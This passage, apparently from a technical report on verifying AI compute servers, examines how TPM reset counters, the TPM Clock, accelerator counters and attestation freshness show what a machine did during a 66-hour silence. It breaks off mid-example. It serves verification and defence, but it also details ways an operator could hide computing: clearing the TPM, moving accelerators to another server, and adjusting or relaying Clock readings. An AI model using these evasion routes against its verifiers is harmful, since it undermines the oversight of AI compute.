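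The operator can also read resetCount before giving its account. If it sees that the count has risen by three, it can declare three reboots, and the match would then prove very little. A match is stronger evidence if the rules require the operator to announce each restart as it happens, through some channel other than the silent machine, because the verifier can then compare the count with statements the operator made before it knew the total.

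### Clearing the TPM or replacing the board

Someone who wants to hide past resets or restarts might clear the TPM. TPM2_Clear is a standard command that removes the previous owner's keys and settings, and administrators have good reasons to use it when they repurpose a server. In the Trusted Computing Group's (2014) reference code, the command generates a new random seed for the owner hierarchy, removes the stored keys of the owner and endorsement hierarchies, and sets resetCount, restartCount and the TPM Clock to zero. It does not change the endorsement seed.

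An operator with full control of a server can probably clear its TPM whatever precautions the verifier asks for. According to tpm2-tools' *tpm2_clearcontrol(1)*, an administrator can block lockout authority, the usual authority for clearing. Anyone who holds platform authority, which normally belongs to the host's firmware, can lift the block.

A verifier can still detect the clear if it enrolled a signing key beforehand, recording the key's public half while it had reason to trust the machine. A key in the owner hierarchy can't survive the clear, because the hierarchy's old seed no longer exists. The server can create a new key and sign valid quotes with it, but the verifier won't recognise the key. The Trusted Computing Group uses the same reasoning to say that zeroing the Clock doesn't harm timestamps. It makes an exception for keys that users can copy to another TPM, so the verifier should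 check at enrolment that the key's attributes forbid copying.

An operator could, however, recreate the enrolled key after a clear if it was made directly from the endorsement seed. The clear leaves that seed in place, and the Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module 2.0 Library Part 3* (2025) notes that users can recreate such primary keys. The recreated key signs the true resetCount, so a verifier that read 41 on Tuesday might read 3 on Friday, a drop that no ordinary restart can cause. This trace is less dependable than a lost key because the count rises again with later restarts, so a believable count signed by such a key does not prove that nobody cleared the TPM.

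The verifier could enrol both an endorsement key, which would give it undisguised counts, and an owner key, which a clear would always destroy.

Replacing the motherboard usually replaces a TPM on a separate chip as well. (A TPM built into the processor goes with the processor.) The new TPM has its own seeds, its own counters and its own certificate from the manufacturer, so every enrolled key disappears. The endorsement identity allows the verifier to distinguish this from a clear:

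| Event | Enrolled owner key | Endorsement identity | resetCount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reboot | Still works | Same | Up by 1 |
| Clear | Lost for good | Same | Starts again from 0 |
| New TPM | Missing | Different | Belongs to another device |

The distinction depends on the endorsement seed staying fixed. In *Re: Relating tpm2_createprimary, Primary Seeds, and tpm2_clear*, an exchange on a developers' mailing list, John S (2020) quotes a developer who says that this seed is generally stable. The developer adds that a command to change it exists, but doesn't recall seeing a production TPM that supports the command. That is only one developer's experience. If someone did change the seed, the TPM would look like a new one, so the verifier would still know that something had happened.

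After a TPM is cleared or replaced, the verifier can't use it to recover the number of resets between Tuesday and Friday. However, the operator can't make the record look continuous to a verifier with an enrolled owner key. The rules can therefore require notice before anyone clears a TPM or changes a board, and an inspection if either happens without notice.

### Accelerators that restart or move without the host

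resetCount and restartCount belong to the host's TPM, so neither changes when an administrator resets one accelerator alone.

A larger gap is that a host's reset counter does not record whether its accelerators ran in another server. Suppose the electrical fault was real and the host stayed off for nearly all of the sixty-six hours. On Tuesday evening, a technician moved the eight accelerators to another server, where they ran until early Friday. The technician then put them back and switched the original host on. Its resetCount rose by one, as the operator had said. The host's record was accurate, including any record of how long it had power, even though the chips had computed for more than two days.

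The accelerators' own certificates would show the verifier that the same eight chips were present on Tuesday and on Friday, but not where they had been in between. The other server's TPM would have counted that server's restarts, but to use that count the verifier would need to know about the server and have access to its quotes.

The host's resetCount goes up by one after either a cold power cycle or a warm reboot, so a rise gives the verifier only a little information about the accelerators. A cold power cycle also restarts any accelerators that are still in the host's chassis and draw their power from it. A warm reboot may not, because some platforms leave the accelerators running.

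### Reset counters on the accelerator

The verifier needs the accelerator's own count to learn how often the accelerator restarted. The claims NVIDIA documents for its GPUs do not include one. Other accelerators have reset counters, but their usefulness as evidence depends on where the machine keeps the count and whether the accelerator signs it.

The Linux documentation page *sysfs driver habanalabs* describes two counters for Intel's Gaudi accelerators and the older Goya chips. One counts hard resets, which restart every internal component except the internal clock generators and the PCI interface to the host. The other counts soft resets, which restart only the compute engines and the engines that move data. Linux presents each counter as a file that programs on the host can read.

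Both files give the number of resets "since the driver was loaded", so reloading the driver or rebooting the host restarts the counts from zero. Suppose the hard-reset count is 5 on Tuesday and 2 on Friday. Someone has reloaded the driver, and the accelerator has had two hard resets since then, but the final count before the reload is lost. A count of 7 on Friday could mean either two more resets or a reload followed by seven. The driver on one host also can't count resets that happen while the accelerator is in another server.

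The accelerator also doesn't sign the numbers that reach the verifier. The operator controls the driver and the operating system that presents the files, so it could alter either one. The counters still serve their normal purpose of helping an administrator find a faulty card. A verifier can use them to check an account it already has other reasons to believe.

A stronger counter would sit inside the accelerator's root of trust and appear in its signed report. It would matter whether the count survived a loss of power:

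| Where the count is kept | What returns it to zero | What the same count on Tuesday and Friday would show |
|---|---|---|
| In the host's driver, unsigned | Reloading the driver or rebooting the host | Very little, if the operator is under suspicion |
| In the accelerator's ordinary memory, signed | Loss of power to the accelerator | Either no resets, or a loss of power and then the same number of resets as before |
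| In the accelerator's permanent memory, signed | Nothing in normal use | No resets in any server |

Only a permanent, signed reset count would do for the accelerator what resetCount does for the host. The count would also stay with the chip when it moved between servers. In the case of the eight borrowed accelerators, each chip would have counted two resets, one in the other server and one on its return, while the host's TPM counted one. The verifier would see the difference and could ask about it.

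Before relying on such a counter, the verifier would need the manufacturer to specify which events raise it. "Reset" can mean a restart of the whole chip or only of its compute engines, and a compute reset need not reload the firmware. Some resets are also routine, such as the compute reset that the Gaudi documentation says Gaudi2 chips perform after a program releases the device. A counter that included these could rise many times in a busy day, making an extra full restart hard to detect from the total. Separate counts, like the two in the Gaudi driver, would avoid that problem.

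When an accelerator has only a driver-level count, evidence from the host can make that count somewhat more credible. If the TPM's two counters haven't changed and the host's measurements show an approved driver, a reboot did not erase the count, and the verifier has some reason to think the driver recorded it correctly. An administrator can still unload and reload the driver without restarting the host, so the count is still only a minimum.

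## Clocks and the time a machine was powered

resetCount can't distinguish a server that lost power for almost three days from one that technicians restarted on Tuesday afternoon and left running without a network cable. The TPM also contains a clock that advances only while the TPM has power. Its readings on Tuesday and Friday should be close together in the first case and more than two days apart in the second.

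A verifier must allow for errors in the clock. It can run fast or slow, and it can lose up to 70 minutes when the power fails. The operator can usually set it forward, but never back.

### Four kinds of clock

People use the word "clock" for at least four things in an AI server:

| Clock | What it measures | What disturbs it | Where a signed reading appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time of day | The date and hour | The operator can set it to any value | Nowhere |
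| TPM Time | Milliseconds since the TPM's timing circuit last started | Loss of power to the circuit | The TPM's signed time report |
| TPM Clock | Milliseconds of powered time, added up across restarts | Clearing the TPM, setting Clock forward, or an unclean stop | Every quote and time report |
| Accelerator timer | How long the chip or a calculation has been running | Usually a reset of the accelerator | Nowhere in the claims NVIDIA documents |

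The time of day comes from a battery-backed clock on the motherboard, which most servers correct over the network. The operator controls both the clock and the correction, so the dates in a system journal are only as reliable as the operator. In its analysis of Clock, the Trusted Computing Group assumes that an adversary may have changed such local clocks.

*SvTPM* (2019), a design for protecting software TPMs in the cloud, gives two reasons why a TPM needs to measure time. A TPM refuses service for a set period after too many wrong passwords, and it can create keys that expire after, say, a day. Neither use needs great accuracy, which may explain why the rules for the clock are so loose.

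Time sets an upper limit on how long the TPM has been running since its last restart. If Friday's signed report gives a Time of ten minutes, the TPM had been running for at most about ten minutes when the report was signed. Time can be longer than the current run because the timing circuit may have its own power supply and keep counting while the rest of the TPM restarts.

Clock accumulates the TPM's powered time across all runs. The TPM disguises the reset counters in quotes signed with some keys, but it does not disguise Clock, so a verifier can read Clock directly whichever key signed the quote.

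Programmers use an accelerator's timers to measure how long a calculation takes. Such a timer might also show how long the chip has run since its last reset, but an unsigned reading would have the same weakness as the Gaudi driver's reset counts.

A software TPM's clock can also be tampered with. *SvTPM* notes that such a TPM has no hardware clock, and that privileged software can manipulate the processor's time counter. An operator who runs a virtual machine's host could therefore control the clock values in the virtual machine's quotes. The estimates below are for a TPM whose clock the operator's software can't replace.

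### What Clock loses when the power fails

Permanent memory wears out if a device writes to it too often, so a TPM may count in ordinary memory and copy Clock to permanent memory only now and then. The Trusted Computing Group allows up to 2^22 milliseconds (just under 70 minutes) between copies. Some TPMs save far more often. One reference implementation saved about every four seconds before its developers changed the interval to the permitted maximum.

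Before an orderly shutdown, the host notifies the TPM, which saves the full value of Clock. After a sudden loss of power, the TPM resumes from the last saved value. It doesn't skip ahead to make up for the loss, although it does so with some other stored values. Otherwise, repeated power cuts would push Clock further into the future, and nobody could set it back.

Suppose the operator's account is true, and the power failed at 3:05 pm on Tuesday, 55 minutes after the TPM last saved Clock. The server restarted at 8:50 am on Friday and sent its report at 9:00 am. Since Tuesday's 3:00 pm report, Clock had advanced by five minutes, lost 55 and then advanced by another ten, so Friday's reading would be 40 minutes lower than Tuesday's. This drop is expected if the account is true, even though a clock that seems to have gone backwards can look like tampering.

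Each quote also includes a flag called Safe. When Safe is on, the TPM guarantees that Clock is not repeating a value it may have reported earlier. After an unclean stop, Safe is off until the TPM next saves Clock. If the TPM saves Clock every 70 minutes, Safe would probably still be off at nine on Friday. If it were on, the verifier might ask whether a backup battery had given the server time to shut down properly, or whether the TPM had already saved Clock since restarting.

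If the TPM starts after an unclean stop and loses power again before first saving Clock, it will next start from the same value, and Clock won't record the short run. Even an orderly shutdown doesn't save Clock while Safe is off. But each fresh start-up of this kind raises resetCount and can leave at most one saving interval unrecorded. Thirty hours of missing powered time would therefore take at least 26 resets, which would be hard to reconcile with an operator's claim that the server restarted once.

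### Who can change Clock

Software can set Clock forward with one command and adjust its speed with another. Both commands require either platform authority, which the firmware holds, or owner authority, which the machine's administrator holds. Here the administrator is the operator, so a verifier should assume that the operator can use both.

Neither command can turn Clock back, so an operator can't use them to hide powered time. The Trusted Computing Group's reference code (2014) rejects any new value lower than the current one. Clearing the TPM resets Clock to zero, but it also destroys any enrolled owner key.

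Setting Clock forward makes the powered time look longer, but it can be innocent. The Trusted Computing Group expects management software to make one large correction after start-up for the time that passed without power, then small ones to keep Clock close to real time. On a server managed this way, Clock would advance by about 66 hours between Tuesday's report and Friday's whether the server had been on or off. The verifier needs to know before any silence occurs whether the operator makes these corrections. Clock remains a record of powered time if the operator agrees not to adjust it.

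A verifier can detect some forward settings by comparing Clock with Time. Both advance at the same rate, and setting Clock forward does not affect Time. The difference between them should therefore stay the same throughout a run:

| Signed time report | Clock | Time | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 500 hours | 40 hours | 460 hours |
| Second, in the same run | 507 hours | 41 hours | 466 hours |

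The two reports are one hour of powered time apart, but Clock advanced seven hours between them, so somebody set it forward by six hours. This check needs two reports from the same run. It can't reveal a change made during a run that produced no reports, or one made on Friday before the first report.

Clock can also run at the wrong speed. The Trusted Computing Group requires its speed to be within 15% of real time, and lets software adjust it by up to 15% to correct an inaccurate oscillator. An adjustment in the wrong direction can add to the oscillator's error, for a worst case of 32.5% according to the specification.

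These rules come from the 2019 version of the specification. The main change that Trusted Computing Group's *New computing specification implements PQC measures to protect users from quantum attacks* (2026) announces for version 185 is support for new cryptographic algorithms, which does not directly affect Clock. A TPM for a PC-type machine must also follow a more detailed profile. Trusted Computing Group's *TCG PC Client Platform TPM Profile Specification for TPM 2.0* (2025), the draft of version 1.07, requires four clock commands, which read the clock, sign a time report, set Clock forward and adjust its speed. The profile added the signed time report in version 1.03 in 2017, so an older TPM may not offer it.

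The 2019 specification leaves the clock's required accuracy to such profiles. But the draft's table of required TPM values includes neither an accuracy nor a saving interval for Clock. Trusted Computing Group's *Errata for TCG PC Client Platform TPM Profile for TPM 2.0* (2026), which corrects the published version, does not mention clocks either. A verifier who wants tighter figures than 15% and 70 minutes will probably have to ask the TPM's manufacturer or measure them.

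### From two readings to powered hours

Suppose Clock is 30 hours higher on Friday than on Tuesday. To turn this into real hours of power, the verifier divides it by the speed of the clock:

powered time = advance of Clock / rate

The rate is the number of hours that Clock advances in one real hour. If Clock runs 15% fast, its rate is 1.15 and it takes 30 / 1.15 = 26.1 real hours to advance by 30 hours, while at 15% slow its rate is 0.85 and it takes 30 / 0.85 = 35.3 real hours. The TPM therefore had power for between 26.1 and 35.3 hours, if Clock lost none of its count at a restart.

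Clock may have lost up to one saving interval at each unclean stop. This can only raise the upper limit, because the TPM had power during the time that Clock lost:

advance / highest rate ≤ powered time ≤ (advance + stops × saving interval) / lowest rate

If resetCount went up by one, the verifier should allow for one stop and a loss of up to 1.17 hours. The upper limit becomes (30 + 1.17) / 0.85, or 36.7 hours. With three stops, it would be 39.4 hours.

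The silence lasted 66 hours. If the TPM stopped only once, it must have been without power for at least 29 of them. The verifier can also work out roughly when the power went off. If Time reads ten minutes on Friday, the last run accounts for ten minutes of the 30-hour advance, and the other 29 hours and 50 minutes came before the restart. If the clock was accurate, the power went off at about 8:50 pm on Wednesday after an orderly shutdown, or as late as 10 pm after an unclean stop. Either time contradicts an operator's claim that the power failed on Tuesday afternoon, unless someone set Clock forward.

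With more than one reset, the verifier can still estimate the total hours the machine was powered but can't tell when those hours occurred. Thirty hours could be one long run or several shorter ones spread over three days.

The same formula can also exonerate an honest operator. In the earlier example, Clock went back by 40 minutes and resetCount rose by one. Adding a full saving interval gives an advance of at most 30 minutes, and dividing by 0.85 gives an upper limit of about 35 minutes of power during the 66-hour silence. The worst-case error of 32.5% would raise this limit to only 44 minutes. Clearing the TPM is the only authorised command that could have produced this result on a server that had run for 64 hours.

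### Calibrating the rate

The TPM specification allows a clock's rate to be off by up to 15%, but a verifier who has been receiving hourly reports can measure the actual rate of a particular TPM's clock.

Suppose that in the week before the silence, the verifier's clock counted 604,800 seconds while the TPM's Clock advanced by 622,944. The ratio is 1.03, so the TPM's Clock runs 3% fast, and an advance of 30 hours corresponds to 29 hours, 7 minutes and 34 seconds of real time.

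The remaining error depends on how steady the clock's rate is. Engineers express small clock errors in parts per million (ppm), where one ppm is a microsecond per second. If the verifier knows the rate to within 20 ppm, the error in a 30-hour reading is about two seconds (108,000 seconds × 20 / 1,000,000 = 2.16 seconds). Without calibration, the possible times span nine hours.

To reach 20 ppm, the verifier must compare readings that are far enough apart. The verifier knows only that the TPM read its Clock after the request left and before the answer came back. If the round trip takes a second, the time between two readings is uncertain by up to a second in either direction. Over an hour, this is an error of up to 278 ppm. It falls to 12 ppm over a day and to less than 2 ppm over a week.

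*An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol* (2025) provides experimental evidence that long measurements are important. It tested a system that supplies trustworthy time to protected programs. The test machines calibrated their clocks against a time server over periods of seconds or less, and the clocks drifted at roughly ten times the 15 ppm (1.3 seconds a day) that the usual network time protocol allows. That protocol observes a clock for between 16 seconds and 36 hours.

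A TPM's rate may also vary by more than 20 ppm, since the specification only requires it to stay within the 15% limit. The verifier can check this by calculating the rate separately for each day of earlier reports. If the daily rates differ by 500 ppm, the error over 30 hours would be 54 seconds. This is still much smaller than the 70 minutes that the TPM's clock can lose in one unclean stop, so after a power cut, a shorter saving interval would reduce the error far more than a better oscillator would.

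The table shows what each level of knowledge about the rate does to the 30-hour example:

| Error in the rate | Least powered time | Most, after an orderly shutdown | Most, after one unclean stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 32.5%, the worst case | 22.6 hours | 44.4 hours | 46.2 hours |
| Up to 15% | 26.1 hours | 35.3 hours | 36.7 hours |
| Up to 20 ppm, at a measured rate of 1.03 | 29.1 hours | 29.1 hours | 30.3 hours |

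The calibrated figures are suitable if the verifier has no reason to think that anyone adjusted Clock's rate. An operator with owner authority could slow Clock during the silence and restore its normal speed before Friday's report, and the rate would look the same before and after the silence. A verifier who takes that possibility seriously should use the first row, which still shows that the TPM was without power for almost 20 of the 66 hours.

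The clock's rate can also change by accident. The Trusted Computing Group allows a TPM to keep a speed adjustment in volatile memory and save it only at an orderly shutdown, so a power cut may undo a correction the operator made weeks earlier. The verifier should measure the rate again after the silence. If it has changed, part of the silence may have passed at each rate, and the limits must cover both rates.

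### When the limits hold

The two limits on powered time rest on different assumptions. If one of these fails, the true figure can lie outside the limits:

| Assumption | Effect on the true powered time if it is false |
|---|---|
| Nobody set Clock forward | It may be below the lower limit |
| Clock never ran faster than the highest rate in the formula | It may be below the lower limit |
| Clock never ran slower than the lowest rate, or paused | It may be above the upper limit |
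| The TPM saves Clock at least as often as the verifier thinks | It may be above the upper limit |
| The verifier has counted every stop that could have cost Clock time | It may be above the upper limit |
| Nobody replaced the TPM, cleared it or restored older data to it | It may be above the upper limit |

For a verifier worried about hidden computing, the upper limit on how long the machine was powered matters most, and that limit still holds if Clock is set forward. Setting Clock forward raises the limit, which can hide the fact that the server was off but cannot make a long run look short. A small advance is therefore stronger evidence than a large one, because it supports the operator's claim that the machine had no power, whereas a large advance could come from a long run or from ordinary management software.

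Stops are harder to count on a server that can hibernate. If the server hibernates soon after an unclean stop, Clock can lose time, because the TPM doesn't save Clock while Safe is off. A later reset then clears restartCount, so the hibernation is no longer counted. On servers that never hibernate or sleep, the rise in resetCount is enough to count the stops. On other servers, an upper limit based on that rise may be too low.

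If neither counter has changed, there was no stop, and Clock should have advanced by 66 hours multiplied by its rate. An advance of only 30 hours could not then be a correct record of powered time, and the verifier should check for a faulty or altered TPM before drawing any conclusion from the other numbers.

The formula also gives the powered time of the TPM, which may differ from that of the server. Clock keeps counting after an orderly shutdown for as long as the TPM has power. If the motherboard supplies the TPM from standby power, Clock could keep counting while the server is switched off but plugged in. The verifier can test for this in advance by leaving a server of the same model switched off but plugged in for a day and comparing Clock readings from before and after.

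The host TPM's Clock would undercount the accelerators' powered time if they had power while the TPM did not. This might happen in a server whose GPU tray has a separate power supply, although the accelerators would still need a working host to give them tasks. The Clock also does not count hours that the accelerators spent in another server. An upper limit of 36.7 hours on the host therefore limits only the computing that the accelerators could have done while installed in that host.

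### Clock drift as evidence

Clock drift is the growing gap between a clock and true time. Two clocks of the same model rarely run at exactly the same speed. *SENSE* (2019), a paper on collecting data from distributed sensors, lists a limit of 40 parts per million for the system clock of the Raspberry Pi, a small single-board computer. That allows an error of up to 0.144 seconds an hour, or about 9.5 seconds over a 66-hour silence.

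Many computer clocks count the vibrations of a quartz crystal, whose frequency depends slightly on how the manufacturer cut it. The frequency also shifts as the crystal ages, typically by a few parts per million (ppm) in a year, and as its temperature changes. A typical watch crystal runs fastest at about 25°C. Away from that temperature it slows by roughly 0.034 ppm times the square of the difference in degrees, so it runs about 3 ppm slow at 35°C and 14 ppm slow at 45°C. Some chips use oscillator circuits without a crystal, and these are usually much less steady. The 15% allowance accommodates TPMs that use such circuits.

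In *Remote Physical Device Fingerprinting*, Kohno, Broido and Claffy (2005) showed that clock drift can help recognise a particular computer over the internet. They estimated the drift from the timestamps that computers attach to ordinary network traffic. Their results stayed consistent when they measured from thousands of miles away, and when the computer moved to another place and another type of connection. The method could work even if the computer was correcting its time of day over the network, because the timestamps often came from a separate, uncorrected clock.

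Later research found that drift can also reveal how busy a computer is, because a busy processor heats up and changes the drift of a nearby clock. Murdoch (2006), in *Hot or Not*, detected this change from a distance and used it to help identify servers whose location was supposed to be secret. However, drift is a poor proof of identity. Arackaparambil and colleagues (2010), in *On the Reliability of Wireless Fingerprinting Using Clock Skews*, studied drift as a way to recognise wireless access points and showed that one device could imitate the drift of another.

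The enrolled key of an AI server's TPM is a better way for a verifier to recognise the TPM than its clock drift. Drift is more useful for checking that the clock of the device holding the key still behaves as it did before. If an operator had extracted the key and was using it in a software imitation of the TPM, the imitation's clock might drift at a noticeably different rate. The imitation might also copy the old drift, so an unchanged rate is only weak evidence that the key is still in the original TPM.

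The size of a change in the clock's rate helps to explain it. A shift of 5 or 10 ppm after a silence could easily come from a warmer room or a different fan speed. Three days is too short for the crystal's ageing to matter much. A jump of 1% (10,000 ppm) is far too large for warming alone to explain, so the verifier should ask about a speed adjustment, new TPM firmware, a repair or a different clock source.

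The verifier can sometimes narrow this down by comparing Clock with a second clock in the same machine, such as the processor's time counter. *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol* found that a program running at a fixed processor frequency could reliably detect jumps and speed changes in that counter. The verifier has to trust the software that makes the comparison, so it would also need good evidence about what the host loaded.

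Drift might help indicate whether the accelerators were working if the counters show that the TPM never restarted and nobody has set Clock forward. The verifier then knows that Clock ran for the whole silence and can calculate its average rate. The watch crystal described above would lose about 2.4 seconds more over the 66 hours at 45°C than at 35°C. The verifier could detect that difference if it could date each reading to within a second. But the weather or a cooling fault could produce the same effect, and many TPM clocks are probably too unsteady for the test. At best, an unexpected rate would be a reason to ask for the electricity records.

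### Measuring time without power

Clock does not directly measure how long the TPM was off. The verifier calculates this by subtracting the powered time from the length of the silence, which it can measure on its own clock. If the server had power for 26.1 to 36.7 hours of the 66-hour silence, it was off for 29.3 to 39.9 hours.

A battery-backed clock can measure unpowered time directly. The one on a server's motherboard keeps running when mains power fails, but the operator can set it and the machine does not sign its readings. The TPM's timing circuit may also have independent power, but the Trusted Computing Group does not require the TPM's Time value to advance while the rest of the TPM is off. It requires only that the value not decrease. A verifier who wants a trustworthy record of unpowered hours would need a separate device with its own battery, clock and signing key, installed before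 the machine stops reporting.

Researchers have also tried to use memory decay to measure how long a device was without power. When a chip loses power, the contents of its working memory decay over a period that depends on the hardware and the temperature. Rahmati and colleagues (2012), in *TARDIS*, used this decay as a rough timer for smartcards and other small devices without batteries. They could measure gaps of a few seconds to several hours from how much of the memory had decayed when power returned, but they had to compensate for temperature and for differences between chips. Once the memory has decayed completely, longer gaps all leave it in the same state, so a verifier could not use this method to determine whether a server had been off for one day or three.

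## Monotonic counters and replayed attestations

A server that loses its network connection may still have power and keep producing reports. When the connection returns, the operator can hand over signed reports as a record of the time offline. The verifier then has to work out when the machine signed each report and whether any are missing. A monotonic counter, whose value can only go up, can reveal missing reports but is poor evidence of signing times.

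### Replayed, forged and relayed reports

Replay means presenting an old signed report as a new one. If an operator answered Wednesday's request with Monday's report, the signature would still be valid and the measurements would still match approved firmware, but the report would only be evidence of the chip's state on Monday.

Forged and relayed reports are also misleading, but the verifier needs different checks to detect them:

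| Kind of report | Who signed it | When | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed | The right device | Before the verifier's request | A nonce or other proof of freshness |
| Forged | Someone other than a genuine device | At any time | The signature, unless the forger has a genuine key |
| Relayed | A different genuine device | After the request | A key that the verifier enrolled for one particular device |

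Anyone who obtains a device's attestation key can forge its evidence, according to *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body. In many cases, therefore, even the device's owner must not be able to extract the key.

A relayed report passes more checks than a replayed one. If the operator forwards the verifier's request to a different, compliant server, the answer will have the right nonce and a genuine signature. Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Trusted Attestation Protocol (TAP) Information Model* (2019), which specifies what information an attestation can contain, leaves protection against relaying to the designers of each protocol. An enrolled key prevents relaying for a host's TPM, because the other server can't sign with it. For an accelerator, an enrolled identity establishes which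 chip answered but not where it was, since the chip could be installed in another server and answer forwarded requests there.

### Ways to show that a report is fresh

The IETF treats evidence as fresh if it still reflects the device's latest state. That state can change immediately after the device signs, so the verifier can only limit how much delay it accepts.

Nonces are the common way to show that an attestation is fresh today, as Tschofenig, Brockhaus and colleagues note in *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Certificate Management Protocols* (2026), a draft internet standard. If the verifier sends a nonce at 9:00:00 and receives a signed report containing it at 9:00:03, the machine must have signed the report during those three seconds, but the measurements in it may date from the last start-up.

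If the device also reports how long it held a measurement before signing, the verifier can calculate the measurement's greatest possible age:

greatest age = (answer received − nonce sent) + (report signed − measurement made)

The verifier times the first bracket on its own clock and the device times the second on its clock, so the two clocks don't have to agree on the time of day. If the host made the measurement ten minutes before signing, the measurement is at most 3 + 600 = 603 seconds old. The verifier has to trust the device's timing of the ten minutes.

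A device with a trustworthy clock could put the time in each report instead. The verifier would accept the report if that time was close enough to its own, allowing for clock error. This works without a request from the verifier, and the device can date each measurement separately. But the IETF notes that many protected environments have no clock of their own, and the operator can set the host's clock.

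In a third method, a central distributor sends a shared epoch value to many devices and verifiers at regular intervals. If the value changes every ten minutes and nobody can guess the next one, a report that contains the current value is at most about ten minutes old. Because the devices share the value, a verifier responsible for 10,000 servers doesn't have to keep track of 10,000 nonces.

Anyone who can delay epoch values on their way to the verifier can make an old report look current. According to the IETF, a connection that detects lost or reordered messages would not prevent this. The verifier should therefore receive the values by a route the operator doesn't control.

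A counter inside the device can also help. A report numbered 501 is later than one numbered 500, but neither number reveals the date. The methods differ most when a machine has been offline:

| Method | Report from a machine that is online | Stored report from a machine that was offline |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's nonce | The machine signed it after the verifier sent the nonce | The machine signed it after the last nonce it received, if the report includes that nonce |
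| Timestamp | The machine signed it at the stated time, if its clock is trustworthy | The same, if the clock kept correct time without outside help |
| Shared epoch value | The machine signed it after the distributor sent the value | The machine signed it after the last value it received |
| Counter | It is later than reports with lower numbers | The same |

### Dating stored reports

To show that a machine signed a report after a certain moment, the report must contain something that nobody could have known earlier, such as a nonce. Showing that the machine signed it before a certain moment requires someone outside to have received the report, or a hash of it, by then. While a server is disconnected, it can't receive new nonces or send anything out. If every stored report contains Tuesday's last nonce and the verifier first sees the reports on Friday, the machine could have signed them at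 any time in the sixty-six hours.

A machine that can receive messages but not send them could include each new epoch value in its next report. A report with Wednesday noon's value can't have been made before then, but it could have been made later, because the operator might have saved the week's values and had the machine sign all the reports on Friday morning.

The TPM's Clock can narrow the range. The Trusted Computing Group describes a method for a device that can't get a nonce from its verifier but can reach a trusted time-stamping service. The service first supplies a signed time, t1. The TPM then signs a reading of Clock together with a hash of that timestamp. Finally, the service adds a second timestamp, t3, to a hash of the TPM's reading. The TPM must have read its Clock between the two:

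time of the reading = (t1 + t3) / 2 ± (t3 − t1) / 2

If t1 is 3:00:00 pm and t3 is 3:00:02 pm, the reading took place at 3:00:01 pm, give or take a second. Every later quote also contains Clock, so the verifier can date the quote by how far Clock has advanced since that reading. If the service dated a reading at 3 pm on Tuesday, just before the connection failed, and Clock is 20 hours higher in a stored quote, the machine signed that quote at about 11 am on Wednesday. If Clock could be 15% fast or slow, the machine could have signed it at any time from 8:23 am to 2:32 pm.

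Clock doesn't count time without power, so the verifier can date quotes by counting from a dated reading only within one run of the machine. It can count forward from Tuesday's reading to date quotes from Tuesday's run, and back from a dated reading on Friday to date quotes from Friday's run. If resetCount shows that another run took place in between, the verifier can put that run's quotes in order and estimate the time between them, but it can't place them on a particular day.

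The dates also depend on nobody having set Clock forward. An operator who adjusted Clock between reports could have a host sign sixty-six of them in a few minutes on Friday, with readings an hour apart. Comparing Clock with Time in signed time reports could reveal this.

### Counters that software can raise

The TPM increments resetCount automatically. Software can also create 64-bit counters in the TPM and increment them at any time, for example to number reports. The Trusted Computing Group's 2019 specification has several rules to stop anyone from using the same number twice.

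Creating a counter requires owner or platform authority, and a server's operator normally has at least owner authority. A new counter has no value and cannot be read until authorised software increments it for the first time. After that, software can only increase the value by one at a time, and no command sets it to a chosen number.

The operator can usually delete a counter, and clearing the TPM deletes every counter created with owner authority. But deletion does not make the old values available again. In the Trusted Computing Group's reference design, the TPM stores the largest value any deleted counter has reached, and a new counter starts above it.

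Suppose the operator deletes a counter that stands at 5,000 and then creates it again. If another deleted counter had once reached 7,300, the new counter's first value will be 7,301. If no counter had gone higher than 5,000, the first value will be 5,001, and the verifier won't be able to tell from the numbers that anyone deleted the counter. The operator still can't reuse a number, because the new counter starts above the old one's last value.

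Some TPMs can also hold a counter that nobody can delete. Creating one requires platform authority, which prevents a temporary owner from leaving permanent counters behind. A verifier could request one when it enrols the server.

An ordinary quote doesn't contain these counters. The TPM signs a counter's value in a separate statement, which has room for a nonce or a hash. Host software can use hashes to link counter readings and quotes in a chain:

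1. The host raises the counter to 501.
2. The TPM signs the value 501 together with a hash of the previous quote.
3. The TPM signs a new quote that includes a hash of the statement from step 2.

The new quote must come after the reading of 501 and before the reading of 502, which will contain the quote's hash, so the operator can't rearrange the reports afterwards or insert an extra one. The counter also makes a discarded chain harder to hide, because if the operator produced ten reports, threw them away and started again from the same point, the replacements would have higher numbers.

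The host could include its accelerators in the chain. NVIDIA's GPUs accept a 32-byte nonce, the length of a SHA-256 hash. The host could send a GPU the hash of the latest counter reading as a nonce, then put a hash of the GPU's report into the next reading. The verifier would then know where the GPU's report belonged in the sequence.

### Counters that skip ahead after a power cut

A TPM writes an ordinary counter to permanent memory each time the counter increases. To limit wear on that memory, the Trusted Computing Group offers a variant for counters that increase often. With this variant, the TPM keeps the current value in RAM and saves it to permanent memory at a clean shutdown and whenever the count reaches a multiple of a fixed step. The step is a power of two and depends on the TPM.

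After an unclean stop, this counter variant skips to the highest value it could have reached before its next save. If it resumed from its last saved value, as Clock does, it would repeat numbers.

In the Trusted Computing Group's example, the step is 4,096 and the saved value is 95,137. After a power cut, the counter resumes at 98,303, so a single power cut can leave a gap of more than 3,000 numbers. The next increment takes the counter to 98,304, which is 24 × 4,096, and the TPM saves that value immediately. If the power fails again before software raises the counter, it stays at 98,303, so the size of the gap does not show how many power cuts there were.

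Unclean stops can happen without a fault. Zimmerman's change to the Linux kernel, *tpm*, made the system send newer TPMs a shutdown command, because a TPM that loses power without one may lose unsaved data. On a server without that change, a routine power-off could leave the same kind of gap as a power cut.

A verifier that wants hourly reports can probably avoid this problem by asking for an ordinary counter, since it would need only 8,760 increments a year. An ordinary counter does not skip numbers when the power fails, so any gap would mean that software had raised the counter or that someone had deleted and recreated it.

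### A folder of numbered reports

Suppose the operator gives a different account of the silence. The network failed just after three o'clock on Tuesday, the server went on saving hourly reports, and the power failed shortly after eleven that night. The server numbers its reports with the variant that can skip ahead, using a step of 4,096. By Friday morning, the verifier has the following:

| Report number | resetCount | How the verifier received the report |
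|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 41 | Live at 3 pm on Tuesday |
| 5,001 to 5,004 | 41 | From storage on Friday |
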